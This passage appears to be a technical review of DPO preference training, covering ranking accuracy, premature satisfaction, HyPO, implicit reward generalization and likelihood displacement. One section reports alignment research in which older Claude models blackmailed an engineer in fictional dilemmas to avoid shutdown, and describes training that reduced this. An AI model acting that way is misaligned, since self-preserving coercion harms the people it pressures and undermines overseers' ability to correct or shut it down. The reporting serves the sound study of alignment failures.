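With 80% agreement and β = 0.1, the last factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million, which adds 13.9 nats to the margin. The ideal model therefore ranks the pair correctly if the reference model's log-probability was 10 nats higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one, but not if it was 20 nats higher.

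The table compares actual and ideal ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm, as percentages. Ideal accuracy depends on β, so the table gives its median over a range of β values.

| Model | Whole response: actual | Ideal | Average per token: actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

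The gaps range from 19 to 59 points. The largest partly reflect length, because preferred responses are usually longer and a longer text has a lower total probability. Averaging over tokens corrects for length and shrinks the gaps to between 19 and 44 points, but a model doesn't sample from per-token averages. A low score on whole responses is also weaker evidence of bad behaviour than it seems, for the same reason that a fall in the probability of one exact wording can be harmless.

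### Why DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues tracked how rankings changed as they trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. Most of the reduction in loss came from widening the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

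The reason lies in the reference model's place in the loss. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $C$ nats, the margin has to move by $C$ nats before the ranking flips. The loss for that pair must therefore fall to

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta C)$$

| Reference model's error (nats) | Loss needed to correct the ranking at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 30 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

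Errors of tens of nats are common for long responses, and training usually stops well before the loss on such pairs gets that low. The pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this problem *premature satisfaction*. DPO reduces a pair's gradient weight once the model has a higher margin than the reference model, even if the model still ranks the pair wrongly. For example, if β is 1, the reference margin is −3 nats and the current margin is −1, the weight has dropped to 12% of its maximum, from 50% at the start of training, while the rejected response is still almost three times as likely as the preferred one. At β = 0.1, the same drop requires margins ten times as large, −30 and −10 nats.

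A better reference model only partly helps. In the paper's measurements on UltraFeedback, even the best-tuned of three versions of Llama 3 8B favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. The proposed remedy, HyPO, treats any negative reference margin as zero. In the example, this restores the push to 73% of its maximum. In a controlled comparison, HyPO ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons. The main benchmark gains are larger, but they also come from a better reference model and an additional target margin. In ablations on two Llama 3 models, the change to negative margins accounted for about half of an 8.9-point average gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

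HyPO gives more weight than DPO to mislabelled pairs, where the reference model's ranking may be correct. It also does not address displacement, since its loss still depends only on the margin. In the example with two refusals, HyPO is identical to DPO because the reference model already ranks the pair correctly.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses learning to rank to describe the same region, where rankings improve but remain wrong. DPO acts like a loss with a target margin for each pair. The reference model sets the target, which is negative when that model favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback have different objectives in that case. That doesn't follow from the formula for the ideal model, which holds for both methods whether or not the resulting ranking is correct.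 The paper notes that the reinforcement learning optimum can also favour the rejected response.

### When ranking and quality part ways

Ranking accuracy can improve while a model's answers get worse. Chen and colleagues followed Pythia-2.8B through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at various points. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss also kept falling, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the drop in win rate.

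This experiment is direct evidence that a model's rankings can't be used to judge its behaviour. It didn't test displacement directly, because it related quality to how far the weights had moved and not to the probability of preferred responses. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the margin too far may damage abilities the model acquired before preference tuning.

### Implicit rewards depend on the wording

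A model's implicit reward can score any response, even one absent from training, so it can be used to test whether a DPO-trained model has learned the preference behind its training pairs or only the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues raised this question in the original DPO paper. Their initial results suggested that DPO models could generalize about as well as models trained with PPO, but they called for a fuller study.

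Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add an output layer that produces a score. They trained both kinds on the same data, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model did better in 52% of experiments on test data from the same source as the training data, and in over 90% on data from other sources. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

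The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to judge the new responses. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to what each kind of reward depends on. An explicit reward is the inner product of a learned vector with the hidden state for the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so they get similar scores. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "Yes" at some position can lower the probability of "Sure" there, although both express agreement.

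The contrast between implicit and explicit rewards is sharpest in a simplified case where responses are single tokens and the hidden states stay fixed. DPO then changes only the output vectors of tokens in the training pairs. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their vectors, so for any prompt their log-probabilities move by the same amount. Their implicit rewards therefore tie, and the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward can rank the same tokens correctly if their hidden states separate good from bad.

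For longer responses, the formula for how implicit rewards change contains the same kind of coefficients as the formula behind the CHES score, which predicts displacement. A coefficient is positive when two positions have the same token and can be negative when the tokens differ. Displacement and the implicit reward's failure to generalize are therefore related, but one can occur without the other. In the single-token case with fixed hidden states, the preferred token can never become less likely, but the implicit reward still does not generalize to new tokens.

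In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained small models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and the implicit reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit reward's accuracy was still 100%, but the implicit reward's was 2%. Accuracy so far below 50% means that training had moved probability in the wrong direction, making paraphrases of disagreement more likely relative to paraphrases of agreement.

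Results on ordinary datasets were less extreme. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
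| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

On UltraFeedback, the implicit reward still ranked reworded responses correctly more than half the time. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's experiments, in which the probability of paraphrases fell faster for rejected responses than for preferred ones. The 2% result is probably due largely to training repeatedly on the same eight responses.

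The third row is the clearest exception to the claim that implicit rewards generalize worse. After training on general chat, implicit rewards scored ten points higher than explicit rewards on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues did not determine why. Lin and colleagues found no such advantage, but they tested shifts between chat, instruction and summarization datasets. Implicit rewards therefore seem to generalize worse when the wording changes and the task stays similar, but not necessarily when the task changes.

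### Negative gradients may help on new prompts

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs that pushing down rejected responses may help on unfamiliar prompts. If it sends probability to unintended places, one would instead expect it to hurt most on those prompts.

They split the DPO gradient into its upward and downward parts and asked which part moves the model towards the answers it eventually gives. First they trained a model fully and recorded its most likely answers to held-out prompts. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they took the inner product of each part's gradient with the gradient of an SFT loss on those final answers. A positive result means that a small step on that part alone would make the final answers more likely.

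In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback. For held-out prompts from the same dataset, the upward push on preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers throughout training. For prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the upward push drove this movement at first, while the downward push on rejected responses worked against it. Later, the downward push moved the model towards its final answers and the upward push worked against it. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late contribution from the downward push.

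Wang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain earlier findings that DPO generalizes to new tasks better than SFT, but the evidence is indirect. Final answers show only what the model ends up writing, and the measurement doesn't distinguish a useful shift from a harmful one. Displacement would also make the downward push decisive on prompts for which training provides no preferred response.

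Their ablations do measure quality. Removing the downward push early in training lowered the win rate, as did removing the upward push late in training, even though each push was working against the final answers at that stage. Both pushes therefore contribute to the result, but neither ablation compares DPO with SFT on unfamiliar tasks.

A modified version of DPO, which shifts weight during training from raising the preferred response's probability to lowering the rejected one's, achieved higher win rates than plain DPO on AlpacaEval with every model tested. A likelihood term, the usual fix for displacement, shifts the weight the other way. Protecting the preferred response's probability late in training may therefore not be the best way to get good answers to new prompts.

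### What laboratories report about alignment training

Developers of the largest models have found that good behaviour in one setting does not always carry over to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop misbehaviour by older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts of the model behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the responses to include reasoning about ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. But training on such dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

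A much smaller dataset worked just as well on the original test and better on the broader audit. In it, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and never has to act itself. Kutasov and colleagues think it worked because it teaches the reasons for good behaviour. In another experiment, training on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such gains survived later reinforcement learning.

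Other results also show that the training examples alone don't determine how a model generalizes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, found that training on stories of misaligned AI affected behaviour in closely related tests, but that the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned ones.

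In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. The team's basic research now includes work on how models generalize.

None of this work isolates likelihood displacement. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT and document training, which have no rejected responses and therefore no negative gradient, so displacement can't explain why their first dataset generalized so narrowly. They attribute the original misbehaviour to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that without relevant examples, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. Aligned behaviour can evidently fail to generalize even when training doesn't lower the probability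 of good responses.

### From new wordings to new situations

The strength of the evidence on displacement depends on how much the new case differs from training. It is strong for other responses to prompts like those in training. Several experiments measured probability moving to responses outside the training pairs, and in some of them, sampling confirmed that the model's answers had become worse.

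The refusal experiment shows that the damage can carry over to new prompts of the same kind. But it covered only one benchmark and two small models, so any estimate of how often this happens in ordinary safety training would be a guess.

Applying these findings to new situations, such as when a model moves from refusing requests in chat to declining harmful actions as an agent, is extrapolation. It is plausible because updates to shared parameters affect prompts far from the training data. But in Yuan's experiment on company filings, performance on a task absent from the preference data fell severely while preferred responses stayed about as likely as before. If a model trained with DPO misbehaves in an unfamiliar setting, displacement is therefore only one possible cause, and preventing it may not fix the behaviour.

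To separate these causes, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same refusal pairs, one with DPO and one with an anchored loss, and stop when both had the same margin and had moved equally far from the reference model. They would then count each copy's harmful actions on tasks unlike the training data, including tasks that involve using tools. If the anchored copy took fewer, displacement would account for at least part of the failure to generalize.
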